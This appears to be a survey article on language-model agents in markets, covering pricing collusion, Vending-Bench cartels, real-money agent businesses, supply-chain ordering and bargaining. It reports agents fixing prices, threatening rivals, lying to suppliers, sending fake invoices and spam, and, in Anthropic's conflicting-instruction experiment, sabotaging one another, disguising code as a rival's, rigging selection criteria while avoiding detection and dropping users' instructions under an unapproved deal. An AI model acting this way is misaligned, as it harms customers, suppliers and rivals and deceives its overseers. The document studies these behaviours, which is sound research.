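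Lin and colleagues chose a market with two goods partly because it rarely appears in published texts, so the models were less likely to have memorised the answer. However, dividing a market between competitors is a familiar idea, and a model could apply it without having seen this exact game.

Habit seems to explain Lee's results best. In 4 of the 20 runs with only Gemini sellers, all four agents stayed at their opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit. The agents described this in their notes as a stable, cooperative equilibrium. A seller that dropped to 1.80 would have earned about 16 times as much in that round, so a little experimenting would have shown that 3.00 was a mistake. After round 30, Gemini and Claude responded to only about one in five new undercuts by cutting their own prices in the next round. Many sellers still didn't undercut them, even though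 it was mostly safe.

The answer probably differs between models. Habit is the best explanation for the cheap models in Lee's markets, which did little or no reasoning before setting a price. The models that wrote out their reasoning responded to patience and information, but it is hard to tell whether they calculated the response or reproduced it from training. Researchers could learn more by forcing one agent to cut its price sharply. A strategic rival should punish the cut and then return to the high price, while one that only matches prices should lower its price and keep it low. None of these studies reports such a test.

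Keppo and colleagues leave the question open because buyers pay the same price whatever the answer. The answer may matter more for remedies, since a warning about penalties seems less likely to work on an agent that only copies the prices around it.

### What brings prices down

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) compared three remedies using DeepSeek-V3.1 and the two wordings from Fish and colleagues. The table shows the results for the profit wording, with seven runs each.

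| Remedy | Agents' average price | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.47 |
| A warning in the prompt that the market is monitored | 1.58 | 1.47 |
| Expected damages deducted from profits | 1.51 | 1.47 |
| A third seller that sets random prices | 1.33 | 1.38 |

With the sales wording, this model charged slightly less than the competitive price even without a remedy.

To calculate the damages, the simulation multiplied the estimated chance that an authority would detect the high prices by the amount each firm had overcharged so far. It showed the agents their reduced profits but not this rule, so the remedy doesn't depend on agents understanding the law or heeding a warning. But it does depend on knowing the competitive price, which a real authority would have to estimate.

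The third seller's prices varied randomly around 1.47. It did not try to undercut the others, but its presence still pushed the agents' prices below the competitive level. Garra points out that such low prices aren't necessarily a good target, and that some of the effect is ordinary competition from an extra seller. A regulator would also have to find or create a real firm to play this role.

Instructions had a much larger effect in Keppo and colleagues' experiment. When two patient GPT-5-mini agents were told to avoid collusion, without being told how, the average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04. Most of Garra's DeepSeek runs stayed above the competitive price after a warning, so supervision may work very differently on different models, although the two prompts also differed. Lee describes a 2026 study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, based on Lin and colleagues' market, in which a ban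 in the prompt did not reduce collusion but outside enforcement did. That study also tested GPT-5-mini, so the market and the wording probably matter as well as the model.

Keppo and colleagues note that even when an instruction works, firms may have little incentive to include it, and an authority would find it hard to check whether they had.

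## Agreements, broken promises and sabotage among agents that communicate

The pricing agents in the last section could see each other's prices but couldn't send messages. Agents that can message each other can also make and break agreements.

In a pricing game that Anthropic described in August 2026, three to eight agents sold the same product. Each paid a wholesale price of 10 per unit and tried to maximise its own profit. This was a Bertrand game, the textbook model in which buyers go to the cheapest seller, so competition should push the price down to about 10.

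When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which niche. By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

An agreement of this kind does nothing to reduce the temptation to cheat. Suppose *N* sellers share a total profit of Π per round at the agreed price, so each earns Π/*N*. A seller that undercuts the others by a cent takes almost all of Π once. If the price then collapses to cost, it earns nothing afterwards. With δ as the weight on next round's earnings, keeping the agreement pays when

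Π/(*N*(1 − δ)) ≥ Π, that is, δ ≥ 1 − 1/*N*

The threshold is about 0.67 with three sellers and 0.875 with eight, whether or not they can talk. But sellers that can talk don't have to guess which price the others have in mind.

Even after the researchers removed every direct channel, Anthropic's agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Anthropic doesn't report how high prices rose in either version of the experiment, so it is unclear how much the private channel would have cost buyers.

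Copies of one model may also break an agreement at the same time. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if nobody does. The agents could communicate, and they settled on the same strategy. They then betrayed each other simultaneously, which sharply reduced their earnings.

### How Vending-Bench Arena works

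The most detailed record of agents making and breaking deals comes from a simulated vending-machine business run by Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) introduced the first version, which tested whether a language model could manage a simple business for a long time without losing track of it. Some models made money in most runs, but every model had runs that went wrong because it forgot orders, misread delivery schedules or got stuck in a loop.

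Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current rules. An agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers on the internet, negotiates with them by email, stocks a vending machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. The machine costs $2 a day, and an agent that fails to pay for more than ten days in a row is eliminated. The instructions name the final bank balance as the only measure of success.

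In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods and send money, but each is scored separately. In the July 2026 round, the agents knew their rivals were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. The agents could also report a rival to management.

### Cartels and broken deals

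In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 competed against Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. It persuaded all three to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, according to the website Claude World. It also told a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you" and got a 40% discount, although it was buying from other suppliers too.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) found that Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than earlier models and found no cases of it deceiving anyone. In one game, the model considered whether a rival might report it for collusion, decided that the rules didn't forbid price coordination, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It often threatened rivals that strayed from the agreed price. In an email, it warned one rival that it and an ally had "far deeper reserves" and that the rival would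 "bleed out first" in a price war. Researchers who study pricing algorithms that don't communicate have to infer such threats from price movements.

The next model, Claude Fable 5, colluded more. In five Arena games reported in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it was the only agent to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did. In Andon Labs' internal business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. This gap is not strong evidence, because two equally collusive models would produce one at least as large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent other agents about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did, and its emails were more than twice as likely to be about coordination.

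In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the run, it considered proposing a price agreement to a rival and noted that the agreement could pass as "market stabilization". It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. But when Andon Labs tried to get it to commit insurance fraud, it refused. Andon Labs tentatively suggests that the model is more likely to avoid misconduct that is easy to detect than misconduct that does serious harm.

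Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, competed in the July round. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price but soon sold below it. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 invented supplier bids, ignored complaints that should have led to refunds and broke cooperative agreements with its rivals. It still proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games.

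A seller can have reason both to join a cartel and to break it, because it gains most when its rivals keep their prices high and it undercuts them. The Arena also ends on a date that everyone knows, which makes promises harder to keep. Nobody can punish a price cut on the last day, so every seller has reason to cut its price then. If the sellers foresee this, a promise to punish cheating on the day before would do little to deter it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day of the year. Real shops rarely know when they will stop competing, so their agreements could last longer.

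### Lies without cartels

By September the pattern had changed. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 did not collude in four Arena games, though all three lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times.

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows it made the number up. Opus 5.5 lied by this definition more than once. On day 200 of one run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the resulting figures were its old distributor's prices. It also said it had bought from that distributor for months, when it had been about three weeks. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it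 paid $1.00. Its own supplier had refused its request for that price, but the competing supplier matched it.

GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods it had never paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 lied to its rivals and wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments.

### Did misconduct pay?

The agents that proposed cartels have not usually won.

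| Arena round | Result | Conduct between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| June | Fable 5 finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 proposed price-fixing, Opus 4.8 accepted, GPT-5.5 refused |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol about $7,400, Opus 5 about $7,000, Kimi K3 about $3,200 | GPT-5.6 Sol undercut its own minimum price, Opus 5 broke agreements |
| September | GPT-6 Sol $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094, Grok 4.7 $7,930 | No collusion |

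Some press reports made collusion look more profitable than it was. Opus 5 averaged $11,182 when it ran a machine alone, but TechRepublic and Vending Times both give that figure as its result in competition.

Finishing order is a poor test of whether cartels are profitable, though. A cartel raises its members' profits together, so the agent that proposed it can earn more money and still come last. Comparing what each model earned alone and against rivals is more informative. If cartels protect sellers from competition, the models in the July round should have lost less by sharing a location than those in September, but they did not. In July, Opus 5 earned about 37% less in the Arena than alone, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 23% less. In September, GPT-6 Sol earned 27% less, Grok 4.7 25% less and Opus 5.5 12% less. With so few games and different opponents each time, the comparison shows only that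 any benefit from the July deals was too small to stand out.

Lying to suppliers was clearly profitable in some deals. The false quote for sodas saved Opus 5.5 about a quarter of the price. But across models, honesty had no clear relation to profit. GPT-6 Astra, which never lied, had the highest average balance for running a machine alone, at $15,515. GPT-6 Sol lied and earned $14,428. Opus 5.5 also lied and earned $9,235, while GPT-5.5, whose quoted prices matched reality, earned $7,524.

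General competence probably affects earnings more than willingness to cheat does. Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 and earned much less, but it also sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers and often left its vending machine mostly empty. Honesty could still explain some of the gap, because Opus 4.7 was willing to lie to suppliers and negotiated prices about half those Opus 4.8 accepted. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year, four times the best model's balance. An agent that far below what is possible has more to gain from running its business better than from cheating. A cleaner test would run the same model with and without permission to lie or collude.

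How well lying works also depends on how well the listener can detect it. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so it could catch the liar by noticing contradictions. At higher rates of lying, Anthropic's Mythos 5 stayed about 85% accurate, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. If buyers and suppliers both use models that are good at detecting lies, invented quotes should work less often.

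### Simulated and real money

Nobody told the agents in these simulations to cheat. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer, Petersson argued that an ordinary business goal can be enough to make unacceptable strategies attractive. But the simulations also give agents few reasons to behave well. An agent is scored only on its bank balance, so customers who feel cheated affect its score only if they cost it money before the year ends. Agents can report each other, which Opus 4.8 treated as a risk, but no authority investigates cartels. Anthropic makes a similar point about agents in general, which enter a market with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to", unlike a company that sells to the same customers for decades.

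The models also often recognize that they are in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway", so the tests could overstate how badly agents would behave towards real people. They could also understate it, since Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude because it expected the simulation to punish collusion.

Tests with real money avoid part of this problem. For Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026), researchers gave each of seven agents $300 and a computer and told them to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, the agents had sent 2,797 spam emails and earned nothing. They had spent about $2,800 on running the models and $360 on purchases. One agent, based on the Chinese model Qwen 3.8, had billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices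 immediately. Misconduct by agents is therefore not confined to simulations.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* set stricter rules, which banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). Three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours from 30 November 2026. Each business had a bank account, a debit card, a website and email.

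| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, even before the cost of running the models. GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it did very little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and turned away paying customers because it read the delivery rule too strictly. Claude Fable 5.2 sold mostly energy-code reports for builders and same-day funeral programmes, but spent more on advertising than it earned.

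The misconduct was minor compared with the spam and false invoices in September. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't yet have. Fable 5.2 refused to give a false birth date. The stricter rules may explain why the misconduct was less serious than in September, but the two tests also used different models.

Make Me a Million-Bench can't show whether agents would form cartels with real money, because the businesses sold unrelated things and had little to agree on. It shows how far the simulated profits are from real ones. Real trading also went badly in Stockholm, where Gemini lost $6,000 running a café before Andon Labs replaced it with a GPT model, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*. Andon Labs now also runs simulated copies of real businesses, so it can repeat a test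 many times in a setting that looks real to the agent.

### Agents with incompatible orders

Agents can also sabotage each other when no money is at stake. After seeing something similar in real use, Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model four hours to rewrite one shared program, each in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. At most one could finish the job as instructed, and each was likely to find that its work had been undone.

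In every model tested, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, when the others were only following different instructions. They then began to protect their own work and attack everyone else's. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other out of the shared computer and disguised their own code. In some cases they disguised it as another agent's, so an investigator could easily have blamed the wrong agent.

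Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model and sorted the runs into four groups. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by withdrawal if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a solution. The rest never settled. Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce 98% of the time, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

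Some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, ended in a truce only after one agent had won by force, given the others their access back and negotiated. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily more cooperative and can use force sooner. Some agents held back. One based on Mythos Preview considered cutting off the others' access but worried about harming "real colleagues", so it apparently didn't treat the situation as just a test.

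The agents could agree truces once they realised that they had received conflicting instructions. They then often apologised in notes left on the system, removed their harmful code and asked a person to decide. In several runs with Mythos 5, they instead held a contest to see which version of the program performed best. The agent working in the language Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught choosing them for that reason. It won, and the other two agents ended the conflict by abandoning their users' instructions, under a deal that no user had approved.

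Competing companies don't normally give each other's agents control of their computers, so sabotage this direct is more likely inside one company or on a system several companies share. A retailer could cause such a clash by accident if it told one agent to clear old stock and another to protect profit margins on the same products. Each agent would keep finding its prices changed back. In Anthropic's experiment, agents in that position suspected an enemy before they suspected a mix-up.

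## Ordering agents in supply chains

Agents can harm each other's businesses without any dispute, because one firm's orders are its supplier's demand. If a shop's ordering agent overreacts to a busy week, the wholesaler's agent sees orders rise more than customer demand did and has to estimate how much of the increase is real demand. Business schools have taught this problem since the 1960s with a simulation called the beer game, and researchers now run the same game with language models in place of students.

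### The beer game

The beer game has a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player ships as much of what its customer has ordered as its stock allows. It also decides how much to order from the next firm up the chain or, if it is the factory, how much to brew. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which an order takes a week to reach the supplier and the beer takes two more weeks to arrive. Every case in stock costs a player $0.50 a week, and every case it still owes its customer costs $1. The players all try to keep the whole chain's cost low, but they can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what consumers buy.

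Customers buy 4 cases a week at first and 8 a week from the fifth week on. Suppose each firm expects next week's order to equal this week's, and wants two weeks' worth of expected sales in stock or on the way. When customers start buying 8 cases, the retailer orders 16, 8 to replace what it sold and 8 to raise its stock. The wholesaler sees its orders jump from 4 to 16 and, by the same rule, orders 40. The distributor then orders 112 and the factory brews 328. Each firm raises its order by three times the increase it saw. The following week the retailer needs only 8 cases, so the wholesaler has too much on order and buys nothing.

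This growth in order swings from the retailer up to the factory is called the bullwhip effect. Hau Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang traced it to four causes in 1997, according to *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026). Firms base their forecasts on the orders they receive, as in the example. They also order in batches, stock up when prices are low, and order more than they need when a supplier rations scarce goods.

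Human error also contributes to the bullwhip effect. In a 1989 experiment, John Sterman found that players did not fully account for the supply line, the goods they had ordered but not yet received. They saw an empty shelf, ordered beer, saw the shelf still empty a week later and ordered again. Croson and Donohue later removed the four causes identified in 1997 from the game, and the bullwhip effect remained.

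### How fast the swings grow

Firms can calm their orders by averaging demand over several weeks. Suppose a firm forecasts from the average of the last *p* weeks and its deliveries take *L* weeks. Each week, the newest demand figure enters the average and the oldest drops out, which changes the forecast by a *p*-th of the difference between them. The firm needs *L* weeks of stock, so it orders

this week's demand + (*L*/*p*) × (this week's demand − demand *p* weeks ago)

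If demand varies randomly around a steady average, the variance of the firm's orders divided by the variance of demand is

(1 + *L*/*p*)² + (*L*/*p*)² = 1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*²

Frank Chen and colleagues published this result in 2000. Sanabria (2026) quotes it in *Supply Chain Networks* as a minimum, because a firm that also keeps adjusting its safety stock will vary its orders more.

With a two-week lead time and a four-week average, the ratio is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. If three firms in a row each forecast from the orders they receive, the variance grows at least 2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5 ≈ 15.6 times, so the typical swing is about four times as large. If all three can see what customers buy and use the same forecast, the formula applies once to their combined lead time, *L* = 6, and gives 1 + 3 + 4.5 = 8.5. Sharing data therefore removes almost half of the variance, and the delays account for the rest.

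Sanabria cites a 2007 study by Cachon and colleagues which found that most real industries, each taken as a whole, don't show this pattern of growing swings.

### Agents against student teams

Long and colleagues gave every position in the game to a language-model agent and compared the results with those of a dozen Georgia Tech teams totaling more than 100 students. The table shows the average cost of a 20-week game. In the last column, the agents also had a spending limit and could see what customers were buying.

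| Players | Cost without help | Cost with both aids |
|---|---|---|
| Student teams, average | $3,207 | – |
| Student teams, median | $1,735 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $11,743 | – |
| GPT-4o mini | $7,093 | – |
| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 | $1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | $2,080 | $1,063 |
| Qwen-3 4B | $728 | $652 |

Long and colleagues emphasise that the best agents' costs were 80% lower than the average student team's, but a few teams with very high costs pull that average up. The best agents' costs were 62% lower than the median team's, and GPT-5 mini without help did worse than the median team. The best student team spent $695.50, only slightly more than the best agents. It is also not entirely clear which model did best, because an appendix attributes the Qwen-3 4B figures to an older model, Qwen2.5 3B.

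Small changes to what the agents were told had large effects that varied by model. Replacing the general goal of minimising costs with a more specific one cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 44% but raised the Qwen model's by 70%. Telling agents the current week's customer demand helped every model. Adding five weeks of past demand and an analysis of its volatility helped GPT-4o mini even more, but the newer models did better with the current figure alone.

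### Agent bullwhip

Costs also varied widely between runs. Long and colleagues had each model play a 25-week game 30 times, with the same customer demand and prompt each time. Qwen-3 4B's costs averaged $1,585 but reached $2,847 in the worst run. GPT-5 mini's averaged $3,927 and reached $8,644, and Llama 4 Maverick's averaged $4,026 and reached $8,912.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent may order 8 cases in one run and 9 in the next. "Agent bullwhip" is Long and colleagues' term for the growth of such differences. The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns how orders vary from week to week within one game, while agent bullwhip concerns how orders for the same week vary between repeated games. For each week, the researchers calculate the variance of a firm's orders across all the runs and divide it by the variance of its customer's orders:

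Ψ = variance of the firm's orders across runs ÷ variance of its customer's orders across runs

If the retailer orders 7, 8 and 9 cases in week 15 of three runs, and the wholesaler orders 4, 8 and 12, the variances are 1 and 16, so Ψ, the wholesaler's variance divided by the retailer's, is 16. Any value above 1 means that the differences between runs grow up the chain. They can also grow over time at a single firm, so the researchers compare each week's variance with the previous week's.

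With Qwen-3 4B agents, the retailer's orders hardly differed between runs, but those of the distributor and the factory differed widely, and more so in later weeks. The differences persisted even when customers bought exactly 4 cases every week, so the agents must have caused them.

A common way to make a language model's answers more consistent is to ask it the same question many times and use the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 answers per order, and the runs still varied widely. They blame poor ordering rules, such as overreacting to backlogs or ignoring beer that is on the way. But bad rules alone don't explain the variation, because an agent that consistently followed a bad rule would make the same bad orders in every run.

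Their mathematical model may explain this more fully. If each firm gives the latest order a weight of 0.2 in its forecast and keeps three weeks of expected demand in stock or on the way, each stage multiplies the variance it receives by at least 2.6. If voting removed 90% of the variance in the retailer's orders, the next three stages would multiply the remaining variance by at least 17.6. The factory's orders would still vary more than the retailer's did before the vote.

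*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) found even larger differences between runs with other models. Four agents each ran one company in a similar chain for 12 periods and received separate scores. In one scenario, a fire stopped production at the supplier's plant. GPT-6 Luna agents played it twice with identical customer demand. The variance of the supplier's production was 8 times that of customer demand in one run and 134 times in the other. Amar tested only three demand patterns and warns that conclusions about how a model handles a disruption may not hold in a rerun.

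Much of the swing within each game came from batching. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions and large amounts in between, although frequent orders cost no more than rare ones. In a few cases, the software recorded an order of zero because the model had hit a usage limit or used up its allowance on hidden reasoning and never answered. A company that automates its ordering could easily make the same mistake of recording a failure as a zero order, and its supplier would think it had suddenly stopped buying.

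### Spending caps and further training

The simplest remedy is a guardrail, a fixed limit on what an agent may do. Long and colleagues capped each agent's total spending at twice total customer demand, so an agent that ran out of stock could not place an enormous order. In the 25-week game, the cap lowered Qwen-3 4B's average cost by 22% and its worst cost by 45%. The standard deviation of its costs fell from 26% of the average to 12%. But someone has to choose the cap without knowing future demand, and if demand tripled, this cap would prolong the shortage.

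Training the model on the game worked better. The researchers had Qwen-3 4B play batches of games with invented demand, then adjusted it to favour decisions that led to lower costs than the same firm's decisions in other games in the batch. They trained one model on the decisions of all four firms, then gave each firm its own copy. The average cost fell to $952 and the highest to $1,353. No order reached 100 cases, even without a cap.

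Training a separate model for each firm on that firm's costs alone made the chain perform worse than no training at all. This is a problem for independent companies, which rarely share cost data with their suppliers and customers. Each company can set its own spending cap, but the better remedy requires cooperation or a software provider that serves the whole chain.

A firm that improves its own agent can also raise costs for the others. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek and GPT agents play the beer game and told them how customer demand varied. The bullwhip effect appeared anyway, and the agents gave too little weight to orders that were already on the way, much as people do. When the researchers gave a stronger reasoning model to just one of the upstream firms, that firm's costs fell but the chain's total cost rose. Each upstream firm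 therefore has a reason to upgrade its agent, even if doing so raises costs for the rest of the chain.

This conflict disappeared when the agents could see each other's stock and backlogs, and costs were lowest when all the agents also had the stronger model. But Long and colleagues found that sharing stock figures often made the bullwhip effect worse. The two teams used different models and prompts, so companies would need to test which data help their own agents.

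### A typhoon warning

The agents in these tests mostly reacted to orders and stock levels. Joo and colleagues tested how agents handle a forecast. Their chain has an overseas factory, an importer, a wholesaler and a retailer, and the importer's goods arrive through a port. On day 11, all four firms learn that a typhoon has a 50% chance of closing the port. On day 15, an update raises the chance to 70% or lowers it to 30%. Any closure lasts from day 17 to day 19.

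Customers buy 4 units a day on average, so a three-day closure holds up 12 units, and a 50% chance of closure means an expected shortfall of 6. In the best of the simple ordering formulas that Joo and colleagues tested, the importer adds only half of that shortfall, 3 units, to its stock target, and the other firms add nothing. Most of the agents ordered far more.

| Who places the orders | Cost in normal weather | Effect of the warning on expected cost |
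|---|---|---|
| Best simple formula | 593 | −8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | +169 |

Each chain faced only 10 patterns of demand, and the increases for Terra and Sol could be due to chance. But the two Claude chains cost more with the warning under all 10 patterns. On average, the warning didn't help any of the agents even when the port did close.

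The Sol, Opus and Sonnet chains ordered about two to four times as much extra stock as a formula that covered the full expected shortfall. Their retailers and wholesalers stocked up too, although they don't buy through the port. In the Sonnet chain, the wholesaler drained the importer's stock, and the importer's backlog tripled when the port closed. The Sonnet agents also took the least account of goods already on order, and at two of the four firms they tended to order more when more goods were on the way.

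In normal weather, however, none of the four chains showed a bullwhip effect, and their orders varied less than customer demand. These models are more capable than most of those in the other tests, so the effect may be fading as models improve. Agents can still be expensive without a bullwhip effect. The Claude chains, for example, held much more stock than they needed.

### Hoarding when supplies run short

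In the typhoon test, the agents were supposed to minimise the whole chain's cost. Independent firms that compete for scarce goods have a stronger reason to order too much.

Suppose a supplier has 60 cases and two shops need 50 each. If the supplier divides the stock in proportion to orders and both shops order what they need, each gets 30. A shop that orders 100 while its rival orders 50 gets 40 cases and leaves the rival with 20. If both order 100, each gets 30 again, but the supplier now has orders for 200 cases when the shops need only 100. It may expand production to fill orders that the shops will cancel once the shortage ends. Dividing the stock according to past sales would remove the incentive to exaggerate.

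Sanabria calculates the effects of exaggerated orders on the world's crude oil trade after the Strait of Hormuz loses 90% of its capacity. Japan, South Korea, India and China depend on the strait most. If every country can order 5% more than it needs, these four receive 11.9 million barrels a day and everyone else receives 14.4 million. If the four can order double what they need, they receive 14.2 million and everyone else receives 12.2 million. Total deliveries hardly change, but 12 countries that could have supplied their customers in full no longer do so, because the inflated orders exceed what they can ship.

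The buyers in that model are equations, whereas *ShortageSim* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) simulates US drug shortages with language-model agents acting as competing manufacturers, a group of hospitals that buys together, and a regulator. When the regulator warned of possible shortages early instead of waiting until they were confirmed, the hospitals' stockpiling rose from 7.7% to 16.9%, while supply hardly changed. The hospitals stockpiled because running out would have cost them more than holding extra stock. The manufacturers did not expand because they were unsure whether the demand would last. They also invested less when they had more competitors, who might take the extra sales.

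Public warnings still had some value. In a separate test, shortages took longer to resolve when the regulator made no announcements at all.

In *The Collaboration Paradox* (Dhar, 2025), agents hoarded even under a scheme meant to make them cooperate, although the simulation was simple and fixed code replaced some of the model's answers. Amar's agents had a public message board and separate scores, and a search of their messages found no harmful hoarding and no proposals for secret payments. But each of Amar's companies had only one customer, so nobody had to compete for stock. None of these experiments shows what rival retailers' agents would do if they all needed the same scarce goods.

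### Why fast decisions help less here

A trading program that reacts a millisecond sooner can take a profit that its rivals miss. An ordering agent can decide just as quickly, but the goods still have to travel. In the typhoon test, an order took four days to arrive, so only orders from days 11 and 12 could clear the port before it closed. The update on day 15 came too late for firms to build up stock, and they could not cancel earlier orders. An agent that decided in a second would have gained almost nothing over a manager who took until the end of the day.

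Speed can multiply an ordering agent's mistakes. Suppose a shop is 10 units short, delivery takes four days, and its agent ignores goods on the way. If the agent checks the stock once a day, it orders 10 units four times before the first delivery arrives, or 40 in total. If it checks every hour, it orders 960. An agent that counted the goods on the way would order 10 units once, however often it checked.

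Automation does help when paperwork causes the delay. If orders reached suppliers instantly instead of after a week, the lead time in the beer game would fall from three weeks to two. With a four-week average, the minimum growth in variance over three firms would fall from a factor of about 48 to 15.6.

Errors also take much longer to surface than at Knight Capital, whose faulty trading program ran for only 45 minutes. In the beer game, a retailer's excessive order takes three weeks to affect the orders that reach the factory. Any extra beer the factory brews in response takes another six weeks to ship to the retailer. The factory sees only a large order from the distributor, so it can't tell whether customers are buying more or an agent three firms away has made a mistake.

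## Bargaining between buying and selling agents

The supply-chain agents in the last section mostly decided how much to buy. When the price is not fixed, a buying agent also has to bargain with a seller or choose among competing offers.

### Dividing the surplus

Suppose the owner of a used bicycle would accept $40 or more for it, and a buyer would pay up to $80. These are their limit prices. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal, and the $40 gap is the surplus they divide. At $60, each gains $20. A stronger seller might get $70, which gives the seller $30 and the buyer $10.

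Each side usually keeps its price limit secret and tries to guess the other's. Opening offers influence these guesses, and language models respond to them too. In the simulated markets of *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the first offer pulled the other side's opening offers towards it, although the agents making them were free to ignore it.

Patience also affects how the two sides divide the gain. In a model that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, they take turns making offers, and each values a gain less the longer they wait for it. Suppose the bicycle's owner values a gain one round later at 90% of the same gain now, and the buyer at only 80%. If the owner makes the first offer, the best asking price is $68.57, which leaves the buyer $11.43. The buyer could gain $14.29 by refusing and making the next offer, but that is worth only $11.43 now, so the buyer accepts. If their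 patience were reversed, with the owner at 80% and the buyer at 90%, the owner could ask only $54.29.

Real negotiations show a similar pattern. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites research on more than 25 million eBay negotiations, in which patient buyers paid less and experienced traders took more of the surplus.

### Project Deal

In December 2025, Anthropic had AI agents trade its employees' belongings. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each person's agent then had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the office's messaging system without consulting anyone. One agent bought the employee it represented a snowboard identical to one he already had. In total, the agents made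 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

Anthropic ran the same market three more times in parallel, without exchanging the goods. In two of the four runs, including the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

| Measure | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
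|---|---|
| Deals per person | About 2 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |

These differences are large for a market with a median price of $12. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38. The agents chose their own trading partners, so some of the price advantage may come from finding better opportunities.

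The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. If people were equally likely to prefer either, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time.

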